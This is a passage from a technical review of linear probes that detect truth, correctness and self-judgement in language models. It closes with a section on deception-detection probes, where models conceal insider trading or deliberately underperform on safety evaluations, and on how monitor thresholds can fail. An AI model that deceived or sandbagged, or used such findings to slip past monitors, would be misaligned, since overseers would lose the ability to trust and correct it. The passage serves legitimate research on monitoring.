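Belinkov's objection that a model may not use what a probe detects also applies to claims that a probe detects belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the analogy of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. Someone who reverses the tips will predict prices well, but those predictions aren't what the uncle believes.

Marks and Tegmark's interventions on false statements about Spanish vocabulary test this more directly than accuracy does. The table extends the earlier comparison between logistic regression and mean-difference probes to other training data and a larger model. A value of 100% means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true statements.

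| Training data | Logistic, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 13% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Cities and negated cities | 33% | 85% | 61% | 81% |
| Larger than | 28% | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Larger than and smaller than | 7% | 26% | 54% | 66% |
| Likely and unlikely text | 5% | 70% | 18% | 68% |

The mean-difference direction has the larger effect in every row, although the gap is small in some cases with the larger model. Adding negated cities strengthens the effect. Adding "smaller than" weakens it, even though it makes the probes more accurate on the same Spanish statements. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

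The last row limits what the interventions can show about truth. In the smaller model, the direction for likely text moves the verdict by 70%, nearly as far as the city direction does. A probable reason is that truth and likelihood almost coincide in the test statements, which are about Spanish vocabulary. A model that judged these statements partly by their likelihood would respond to both directions. Repeating the experiment on negated vocabulary statements, where the correlation is reversed, would better separate the effect of truth from that of likelihood.

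### A general truth direction and a polarity-dependent one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements with two directions instead of one. Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, a statement's activation is

x = y·t_G + y·p·t_P

The general direction t_G separates true from false statements regardless of polarity. The polarity-dependent direction t_P separates them one way for affirmative statements and the opposite way for negated ones. In the city statements, the product y·p is +1 when the city is in the country and −1 when it isn't. So t_P carries the same information as "close association" and as the direction Schouten and Bloem found for whether a statement would be true without "not".

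Suppose t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2), so that association is represented more strongly than truth. A mean-difference probe trained on the two affirmative statements below has the direction (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). With all four statements, the average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false activation is (−1, 0), so the direction is (2, 0).

| Statement | y | p | Activation | Score, affirmative training | Score, training on both |
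|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

The first probe, trained only on affirmative statements, has an AUROC of 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones. In its training data the polarity p is always +1, so the truth label y always equals y·p, and the probe learns the sum of the two corresponding directions, t_G and t_P. The second probe is also trained on negated statements, where p is −1 and y and y·p differ. The contributions of t_P then cancel, and the probe learns only t_G.

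For any two vectors, the first probe gives a true negated statement the score

2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The probe therefore reverses true and false on negated statements if t_P is longer than t_G, and ranks them correctly if t_G is longer. It can work on negated statements without being trained on any, if the model represents truth more strongly than association.

By the same algebra, a few negated examples may not be enough. If a share q of the training statements is negated, and half of each kind is true, the direction becomes 2[t_G + (1 − 2q)·t_P]. With the vectors in the example, more than 37.5% of the training statements would have to be negated for the probe to classify negated statements correctly. Levinstein and Herrmann's 550 negated company statements made up about 3% of their training data. The formula does not exactly describe their probes, which were neural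 networks, but this imbalance may have contributed to the poor results.

The formula also leaves out the direct effect of the word "not", which shifts the activations of all negated statements by the same amount. This shift does not change how a linear probe ranks negated statements against each other, but it can put most of them on the same side of the threshold and bring accuracy on them close to 50%.

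Bürger and colleagues' classifier, called TTPD, takes this shift into account. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the steps of their version:

1. Subtract the average activation and use least squares to find the direction that best predicts the truth labels.
2. Use logistic regression to find a second direction, which predicts whether a statement is affirmative or negated.
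3. Project each activation onto both directions.
4. Compute a weighted sum of the two projections and a constant, and turn it into a probability with σ.

In *Truth is Universal*, TTPD classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. A harder test was to detect lies that the model itself told after receiving some context. TTPD, trained only on simple statements, did this with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The two-dimensional pattern appeared in several models from the Llama and Gemma families.

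A reader of Bürger's online summary asked whether t_G is a basic feature of the model or a combination of other features that happens to work on the training data. If it is a combination, it might fail on French text, for example, just as probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Bürger conceded that the experiments cannot rule this out, but noted that t_G worked on new topics, new sentence types and the lying scenarios.

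### How the two directions change across layers

Bürger and colleagues analyzed one layer of each model, while Poulis and colleagues measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had used, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

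These figures match the algebra well. Variance grows with the square of a vector's length, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should score negated ones in reverse while t_P has the larger share of the variance. The city probes did this at layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, where t_G has the larger share, the same kind of probe ranked negated statements well. A researcher who tested only affirmative statements would have seen no reason to prefer the middle layers.

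Choosing a later layer may not always be enough for a probe to handle negation. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negation in the last nine layers of LLaMA-30B. Their model was older, their statements were more varied and their probes were nonlinear, and these differences could explain why they did not see the same recovery.

### Counting, arithmetic and a request to judge correctness

A statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" requires the model only to recall a fact. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require the model to count or calculate. The table gives examples and, for each task, the share of the activations' total variance that lay along that task's own truth direction at layer 25.

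| Task | Example | Variance along truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3% |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
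| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

Truth is far less salient for counting and arithmetic than for simple facts, which would be a problem for unsupervised probes.

Labeled probes also had difficulty. One trained on single facts worked on negated facts and pairs of facts, but much less well on lists of five cities. Training on the harder task of lists of two cities did not solve this, as that probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. When probes were tested on the list length they were trained on, most of the decline in performance came between two and three cities. With two, the model can check whether both are in the country without counting. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation did much worse on two, and probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three.

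The low score on lists of five shows that the probe was narrow, since a different probe could read the information in the activations. The limit of 0.82 is harder to interpret. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the counting questions, so the activations may lack a clear truth signal because the models did not work out the answers. Longer lists also make longer sentences, which could affect the probes in other ways.

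They then asked the model to judge each statement, putting "Is the following correct?" before it and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions with and without this request were almost at right angles, and some probes trained without it did much worse on activations from prompts that included it. But probes trained with such requests transferred better from arithmetic to simple facts. The average AUROC at layer 25 rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for one-operation arithmetic, and to 0.96 for two-operation arithmetic, which had transferred poorly. The benefit may depend on the model family, since in the Gemma models it appeared mainly in transfer from counting to simple facts.

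Extra text alone did not improve transfer. When Poulis and colleagues replaced the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence.", the probes transferred about as well as with no prompt. When they kept the question but left out "Answer:" at the end, the truth directions stayed close to those from the bare statements.

One possible reason is that the last token before an answer contains the verdict the model is about to give. A probe trained there might work across tasks because the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" are the same for arithmetic and geography. Such a probe would be less useful for finding knowledge that the output conceals, because it could follow the planned answer even when that answer is false. The experiments contained no deliberately false answers, so they do not test this.

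### Statements that look less like training text

A probe may also fail when a statement's wording changes but its meaning does not. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of questions and answers. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the text into French and Spanish, and rearranged sentences to sound like the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They also negated the statements and reversed the labels.

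Unlike Levinstein and Herrmann, they trained a new probe on each altered dataset. If a probe trained on ordinary sentences fails on Yoda sentences, it may have learned something specific to ordinary ones. If a probe trained on Yoda sentences also fails on them, true and false statements are less separable in the activations.

To measure how unfamiliar each version was, they used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to the tokens of a text:

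perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)]

Here N is the number of tokens and uᵢ is the i-th token. For OLMo, a model with public training data, versions with higher perplexity tended to contain fewer word sequences from that data (correlation −0.69), which supports using perplexity in this way.

For Llama 3.1 8B, linear and nonlinear probes both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements, and both got worse as perplexity rose. A third method, P(True), prompts the model to say whether a statement is correct and uses the probability of its answer. Its performance declined more steeply than that of either probe. The effect varied greatly across models. On the same statements, the regression slope for the nonlinear probe was −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, so the larger model was not more robust. For multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered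 correctly, separability started higher but fell about as fast as for the full set.

Two kinds of change did not fit the trend. Translation hardly affected perplexity but lowered the AUROC considerably, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity cannot be the only cause of lower AUROC. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the new probes, whether linear or nonlinear.

### Shallow knowledge or a narrow probe

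Probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, but probes trained on negated statements work well. The activations therefore contain the information needed to classify negated statements, which largely settles the case of negation. Haller and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the trained probe rather than to the model's representations. The two-direction account and the recovery in later layers support this reading.

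For the other changes, Haller and colleagues conclude that models acquire shallow knowledge that depends on familiar wording. Two results support this conclusion. Probes trained on the altered text did badly, which a narrow training set can't explain, and the model's own verdicts, measured by P(True), also got worse.

Still, the experiments may underestimate how much knowledge the models encode. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for the original statements and used the same layer for the altered ones. Poulis and colleagues found that true and false statements become separable in later layers when they require more processing, and the same could happen with garbled statements. The probes also read only the final token, which can change when a sentence is reordered or punctuation is inserted. Some changes may also remove content. Up to five random character edits in a short statement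 can make a city's name unrecognizable, even to a model that encodes the city's location. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that natural paraphrases would be a better test but are hard to generate automatically.

The evidence therefore shows that the truth signal at one layer and token depends strongly on wording in many models. It does not show that the models lack the underlying facts. A probe trained on clean sentences would make errors on unusual text if the probe were too narrow or if the signal were missing. More varied training statements would help a narrow probe, while a missing signal would require a different layer or token, or a better model.

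More varied statements also have a limit, which Levinstein and Herrmann trace to the labels. People can label only statements whose truth they can establish, which excludes disputed claims and loose ones such as "France is hexagonal". For the remaining statements, "true" almost always matches "true and easy to verify" or "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can separate truth from popular belief by including known misconceptions labeled as false, but if every available authority is wrong about a claim, its label will be wrong too.

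## Correctness labels, answer confidence and the model's own judgement

Labels can also come from the model's own answers. The model answers a set of questions, an answer key marks each answer as right or wrong, and a probe learns to separate the activations of the two groups. Such a correctness probe could warn users about errors in text the model just wrote. Its labels record whether the answers are correct, but a model is usually more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, and more likely to judge them correct afterwards. The probe may therefore detect the model's confidence or its judgement of its own answers instead of correctness.

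### Why the three quantities usually agree

If a fact appeared often in a model's training data, the model tends to recall it correctly, give the answer a high probability, and reply "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. With an obscure fact, it is more likely to do none of these. When the three vary together like this, a single binary label tracks correctness, confidence and the model's own judgement.

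Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured how closely a model's judgement of whether an answer is correct can match its actual correctness. They tested Qwen2-7B on standard question sets using P(True), the probability the model assigns to an answer being correct. The AUROC for correctness was 0.952 on science exam questions, 0.931 on factual claims and 0.925 on common-sense questions. A probe that detected only the model's own judgement would therefore look like an excellent correctness probe on these datasets.

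### Four cells and three directions

Lu designed a test around cases where the two labels disagree. The model answers each question eight times. Lu keeps only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and picks one of each at random. Lu then asks the same model about each answer, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" The model counts as endorsing an answer if its probability for "Yes" is at least 0.7, and as rejecting it if that probability is at most 0.3. Lu drops the pair if either probability falls in between. Lu takes the activation from the last token of the answer, before the request for a judgement.

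This gives four cells: A (right and endorsed), B (right but rejected), C (wrong but endorsed) and D (wrong and rejected). Write μ_A, μ_B, μ_C and μ_D for the average activations. When the labels agree on every example, only A and D occur, and a mean-difference probe has the mixed direction

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

To isolate self-judgement, Lu compares endorsed with rejected answers among the right ones, does the same among the wrong ones, and averages the two differences. The correctness direction swaps the roles of the two labels:

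W_self = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

W_correct = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

In the sum of these two directions, μ_B and μ_C each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel:

W_self + W_correct = ½[2μ_A − 2μ_D] = μ_A − μ_D = W_mix

The identity holds for any four vectors, so a probe trained only on agreeing examples mixes both directions in proportions that depend on the model.

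For example, suppose that correctness adds the vector c = (1, 1) to an activation when the answer is right and −c when it is wrong. Suppose also that self-judgement adds s = (0, 3) when the model endorses the answer and −s when it rejects it. The three directions are then W_mix = (2, 8), W_self = (0, 6) and W_correct = (2, 2).

| Cell | Answer | Judgement | Mean activation | W_mix score | W_self score | W_correct score |
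|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Endorsed | (1, 4) | 34 | 24 | 10 |
| B | Right | Rejected | (1, −2) | −14 | −12 | −2 |
| C | Wrong | Endorsed | (−1, 2) | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| D | Wrong | Rejected | (−1, −4) | −34 | −24 | −10 |

All three directions rank cell A above cell D, but their scores on B and C distinguish them. A probe for correctness should score B above C, and a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse. W_mix scores C above B by 28. In general, its score for C minus its score for B is 4(|s|² − |c|²), so the longer of the two vectors determines which cell it scores higher.

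W_correct also ranks C above B, even though its formula balances the two judgements. This happens because c and s overlap (both have a positive second component), so an endorsed answer gains some score on W_correct whether or not it is right. Among answers with the same judgement, W_correct still ranks right above wrong (10 against 2, and −2 against −10). The direction (1, 0) would separate right from wrong answers perfectly across all four cells. A reversed ranking of B and C therefore shows what a particular direction tracks, but the activations may still contain separate information about correctness.

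### Which label the probes followed

Lu tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on math problems and on questions about which actor played a given film character. The next table shows the AUROC, averaged over the middle and later layers, when Lu fitted a direction in one domain and tested it on the B and C answers of the other. The last column is for an ordinary mean-difference probe, which is fitted on all the training answers using only their correctness labels.

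| Model | Training → test | W_self, for self-judgement | W_correct, for correctness | Ordinary probe, for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.278 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → math | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.347 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → math | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Math → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.279 |
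| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → math | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.212 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Math → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.126 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → math | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.314 |

W_self predicted self-judgement better than chance in every case. The ordinary probe was trained without self-judgement labels, but in every case it ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that the model rejected.

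An ordinary probe can pick up self-judgement if the model endorses its right answers more often than its wrong ones. In this sample, Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of its right film answers and 41% of its wrong ones. W_correct removes this imbalance by weighting the four cells equally, but its results are almost the same as the ordinary probe's, except on OLMo when trained on films. Most of the reversal must therefore have another cause, possibly overlap between the two vectors, as in the example. The endorsement labels may also be too coarse. If the model gives endorsed answers a "Yes" probability of 0.99 when they are right and 0.75 when they are wrong, W_correct will still contain some self-judgement.

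W_correct did little better within a domain, although Lu describes the result as one about transfer between domains. On new questions of the same kind as its training questions, its AUROC on conflicts was between 0.219 and 0.483 in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on math, with 0.693.

An analysis of all four cells shows that W_correct does carry some information about correctness. Lu compared answers to the same question and estimated how much each label contributes to the score. After transfer, correctness contributed positively to W_correct's scores in every case, with coefficients from 0.098 to 0.226. As in the worked example, self-judgement contributed more, with coefficients from 0.347 to 0.685.

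The directions also transferred to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and to a two-choice version of TruthfulQA. There Lu inserted each answer letter into the conversation as the model's reply, instead of letting the model choose. Across 16 combinations of model, training domain and test set, the AUROC of W_self for self-judgement ranged from 0.544 to 0.823, and that of W_correct for correctness ranged from 0.206 to 0.487.

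### Controls and limits of the conflict test

Answer confidence is the most obvious alternative explanation, since a model might endorse answers to which it had assigned high probability. Lu therefore removed the part of each score predictable from the answer's average log probability and length. W_self still exceeded W_correct by 0.180 to 0.751 AUROC in the eight math and film tests. Among Qwen2.5-7B's conflicting film answers, log probability predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.692, so it tended to be higher for correct answers that the model later rejected. Among OLMo's conflicting math answers, it instead predicted the model's judgement, with an AUROC of 0.768.

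Random directions and shuffled training labels gave gaps near zero. To check that the result did not depend on the word "Yes", another control replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y, in both assignments. All 16 gaps on MMLU and TruthfulQA remained positive, although four were uncertain because Llama and OLMo had only 13 and 4 right-but-rejected MMLU answers, respectively. The clearest exception came from a control for answer letters and log probability, which reduced OLMo's gap to −0.030 with training on films and testing on TruthfulQA.

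The sample contains only questions that a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and only confident judgements. Between 25% and 45% of the sampled math and film answers are conflicts, but because the sample is so selective, this range doesn't measure how common conflicts are in ordinary use. OLMo was often unsure, so only 362 of its 1,584 eligible math pairs remained. No model tested has more than 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may represent correctness more distinctly.

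Lu also measured self-judgement but did not manipulate it, and did not test whether the models use these directions. The study covers directions made from averages, so a nonlinear probe, or a linear one trained to separate right from wrong in all four cells, might do better. The study is still a strong reason not to conclude that a probe detects correctness just because it transfers well.

### A verdict that forms before anyone asks

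Lu's directions predict a judgement from an activation that occurs before the prompt asks for the judgement. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions together with its own answers and asked it to rate its confidence. The model could either compute the rating at the last token of the prompt, just before replying, or evaluate the answer earlier and retrieve the result.

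The evidence favors retrieval. The line break right after the answer, before the request for a rating, was the crucial position. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activation there with one from a question on which the model had low confidence, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had much less effect. When they prevented the last token of the prompt from drawing directly on the question and answer, no more ratings changed than with a control. With a short prompt, blocking that token's access to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings.

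Stated confidence was also distinct from token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's log probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38.0%. Elsewhere, Kumaran and colleagues report about 75% for the same position. Yet average log probability and stated confidence predicted correctness about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.71. A correctness probe that reads activations near the end of an answer could therefore benefit from either one.

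The probes in this study could also decode stated confidence at tokens where interventions had no effect on the rating, so decoding alone would not have shown that the line break affects the rating more than the token after it does.

### Whether probes do better than the model's confidence

Early work often found probes more accurate than the model's output, and some researchers concluded that models encode knowledge that their output doesn't reflect. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this claim in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are now old and weak models, using general yes/no questions (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). The probes were more accurate in all six comparisons, but the margin for GPT-J ranged from 0.7 percentage points on BoolQ to 20.6 on CREAK.

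The probes' confidence was also better calibrated. Confidence is well calibrated if answers given 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. If a model assigns its answers a probability of 95% but only 70% of them are right, it is overconfident, and a probe trained on correctness labels can learn to correct this. But the probe may have learned only how reliable the model is on each kind of question.

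Liu and colleagues counted the questions on which the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, to see how often the model seemed to represent the right answer while giving another. Only CREAK had many such questions, and the probe also made many errors there. In most other disagreements, either the probe or the output was unsure. A weighted average of the two was more accurate than the probe alone in four of six cases, so the output contained information that the probe had missed. For GPT-J on SciQ, for example, averaging raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%. The probes also had the advantage of being trained on labeled examples. When GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on labeled examples, it was 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points more accurate on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ.

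A similar comparison with newer models that write code gave the probes even less of an advantage. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, labeled each program by whether it passed its tests. They compared only attempts at the same problem, so that differences in difficulty between problems could not help the probe. In DiffuCoder-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for a confidence measure based on the spread of the model's token probabilities. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe had 0.677 and log probability had 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison used only 19 problems, so it can't show that the two methods are equally good. But a high AUROC for correctness doesn't show that a probe detects more than the model's confidence.

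The DiffuCoder probe distinguished correct programs from versions with one small error, such as "<" replaced with "<=", with an AUROC of 0.670. Broad differences in style can't explain this result, but the probe may have detected that the model assigned the altered code a lower probability.

### Entropy targets and correctness targets

A model's confidence is a poor substitute for correctness when the model is confidently wrong. Cho and colleagues found that probes did much better than P(True) on TruthfulQA, which contains questions about common misconceptions. In Qwen2-7B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, while a classifier based on the average activations of right and wrong answers had 0.929. P(True) scored 0.64 in another comparison with the same model, so the size of the gap depends on the setup. On the three standard datasets, the same classifier and P(True)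 were within about 0.03 of each other.

Cho and colleagues also tried replacing the correctness labels with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They sampled five answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. The entropy is 0 if all five answers have the same meaning, and about 0.67 if three mean one thing and two mean another.

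Probes trained to predict this entropy failed to separate right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, whereas probes trained on correctness labels succeeded. The entropy probes failed because entropy itself was a poor predictor of correctness, with an AUROC of only 0.58. It averaged 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, both close to zero. Even a perfect entropy probe would have had this weakness, because a model that repeats the same misconception five times gets the same target as one that repeats a fact.

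These results are consistent with Lu's. On TruthfulQA, correctness and self-judgement often disagree within the training data, so a probe can't fit the correctness labels by detecting self-judgement. Training on such disagreements is the remedy for aliased labels, and it worked within the dataset. However, probes trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly, with an average AUROC on the three other datasets of between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. They may have learned something about misconceptions rather than correctness in general. Answer length does not explain the results, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.54.

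Training on several datasets together raised transfer to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models. But at least for Qwen2-7B, self-judgement predicts correctness almost perfectly on the test datasets, so the improvement doesn't show whether the jointly trained probes detect correctness or self-judgement. A test like Lu's, on answers where the two conflict, could show which one they detect.

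The answers in this study came from the datasets, and the models only read them. A probe that detects false answers written by someone else may not detect a model's own errors, because the gap in knowledge that caused the error may also affect the activation.

### True, false and neither

A binary label has no place for claims about which a model has no information. The probe has to put them somewhere on the scale from false to true, and a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure or that the probe can't read its activations. The same gap contributed to the overconfidence of unsupervised probes on normative political claims. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* proposes a third label, "neither", as part of a design that targets three assumptions behind ordinary truth probes:

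- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one axis, so whatever is not true must be false.
- The labels that people assign match what the model has learned.
- The last token of a statement contains the truth signal.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, with affirmative and negated versions in each group. They added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," because a model can't have learned whether these are true.

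For the third, they used multiple-instance learning, which attaches a label to a group of items without saying which item justifies it. Here the group consists of the activations of all tokens in a statement. Training a probe for "true" takes three steps:

1. A linear classifier finds the tokens in true statements that differ most from the tokens in all other statements.
2. The highest-scoring tokens get the label 1 if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia." All other tokens get 0.
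3. A second linear classifier learns to separate the tokens with these new labels.

The same procedure produces probes for "false" and "neither", and a final step turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Conformal prediction then determines when the probe should abstain. It uses labeled statements held out from training to choose a cutoff. In a simple version, if the right label had a probability of at least 0.4 for 90% of these statements, the cutoff is 0.4, and the method returns every label that reaches it. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 for true, false and neither give the single answer "true". With 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the result contains both "true" and "false", and with 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 it is empty. If new statements resemble those used to set the cutoff, the returned set contains the right label about 90% of the time.

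The tests covered 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave the binary probes, including mean-difference and TTPD, the same option to abstain and counted abstention as "neither". These probes still often classified statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. Abstention helps a binary probe only when a statement falls near its boundary, and many of the invented ones did not. When prompted directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. The new probe transferred better to other topics than every alternative, and it lost little accuracy when it was applied to all tokens instead of just the last.

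They also shifted activations along each probe's direction just before the end of a statement. They measured how much more this changed the probability of the right ending than that of a random one, relative to the noise. The effect was 0.439 for the new probe's "true" direction, 0.411 for TTPD and 0.155 for the mean-difference probe. So TTPD's direction affected the output almost as much as the new probe's, even though TTPD classified the three labels less well.

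Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude from the angle between the "true" and "false" directions that models do not encode truth and falsehood as opposites. But the probe design could produce such an angle even if they were opposites. Suppose that true statements have an average activation of (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and invented ones (0, 2). A mean-difference probe for "true" against everything else has the direction (1.5, −1), and one for "false" has (−1.5, −1). Their cosine similarity is −0.38, rather than the −1 of opposite directions, because both point away from the invented statements. The angle is therefore better evidence that "neither" statements lie off the true–false axis than that truth and falsehood are asymmetric.

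In these data, every statement with the third label, "neither", contains made-up names, so a probe could detect unfamiliar words instead of missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad recommend validating the label on more natural examples, such as events that happened after the model was trained.

The second assumption remains partly in place, because a database still supplies the labels for real things. The claim that Bissau is in Congo counts as false even for a model that has learned nothing about Bissau. The conformal guarantee has the same limit, since it covers the database's label and not the model's.

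## Labels taken from honest and dishonest instructions

Labels taken from instructions to be honest or dishonest do not require an answer key, unlike correctness labels. Researchers hope that a probe trained on these labels will learn to detect an intention to deceive, which matters more for monitoring than ordinary mistakes. But the labels also record which instruction the text contains and, depending on the replies, whether the model obeyed it.

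### One statement under two instructions

Much recent work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), which adapted its training pairs from earlier work by Zou and colleagues. One instruction in each pair is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "an honest" with "a deceptive" (*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). After both instructions, the researchers insert the same fact as if the model had written it, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth. A logistic regression is then trained to predict, from the activations during this reply, which instruction the model was given.

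Training leaves out the last five tokens of each reply. This usually removes the words that make a short statement true or false. For example, the remaining text might be "The blue whale is the", which could continue with "largest" or "smallest". The probe therefore has to rely on how the instruction changes the activations.

The table shows what the labels can and cannot separate. A 1 means yes and a 0 means no.

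| Instruction | Inserted reply | Label "honest" | True | Obeys the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | The blue whale is the largest mammal. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Be deceptive | The blue whale is the largest mammal. | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Be honest | The blue whale is the smallest mammal. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Be deceptive | The blue whale is the smallest mammal. | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each statement appears under both the honest and the dishonest instruction, so its topic, wording and truth can't predict the label. But every text with the dishonest instruction is labeled deceptive, so the intention to deceive can't be distinguished from the instruction itself.

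Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues inserted only true facts, so only the first two rows apply to their data. In those rows, the label also matches whether the model obeyed its instruction, and the "deceptive" examples contain no lies, only facts that the model should not have stated under that instruction. Leaving out the final tokens weakens this confound, but may not remove it if the model anticipates how the sentence will end. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested the probe on true answers that broke a formatting instruction and false answers that followed it. The probe's AUROC for truth was only 0.170, so it does seem to respond to obedience.

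### Detection rates and a threshold error

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on replies the model wrote itself in more realistic situations. In some, it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, and others were role-plays in which a character had a reason to lie. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, which is high for a probe trained on simple facts.

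A monitor also needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. A reply's score is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of the averages for ordinary replies. The code instead pooled the tokens from these replies and took the 99th percentile of their individual scores. With the correct calculation, the detection rate on the role-play dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

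It is surprising that the pooled tokens gave the higher detection rate, because single tokens vary more than averages, which would normally raise the threshold. Cooney and colleagues don't explain the result, but differences in reply length could. Suppose that 98 of 100 ordinary replies have 100 tokens each, none of which scores above 1. The other two replies have 10 tokens each, all scoring 3 in one reply and 4 in the other. These 20 tokens are 0.2% of the pool, so the 99th percentile is at most 1. A threshold of 1 would flag both short replies, or 2% of all replies. To flag only one, the threshold has to lie between 3 and 4, and the probe then misses a lie with an average score of 2, which a threshold of 1 would catch.

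The correction leaves the AUROCs unchanged, but it matters to anyone using the probe as an alarm. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate.

Cooney and colleagues then tested this kind of probe more broadly, on models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They used trivia questions with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. The median balanced accuracy was 0.84, where balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of lies and honest replies classified correctly. Accuracy tended to be higher on more capable models. It was close to chance on models trained to lie.

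### How much depends on the instructions

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which choices in this design matter most. They varied the instruction pair, the inserted facts, the tokens and the layer, and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated the analysis on a larger model.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
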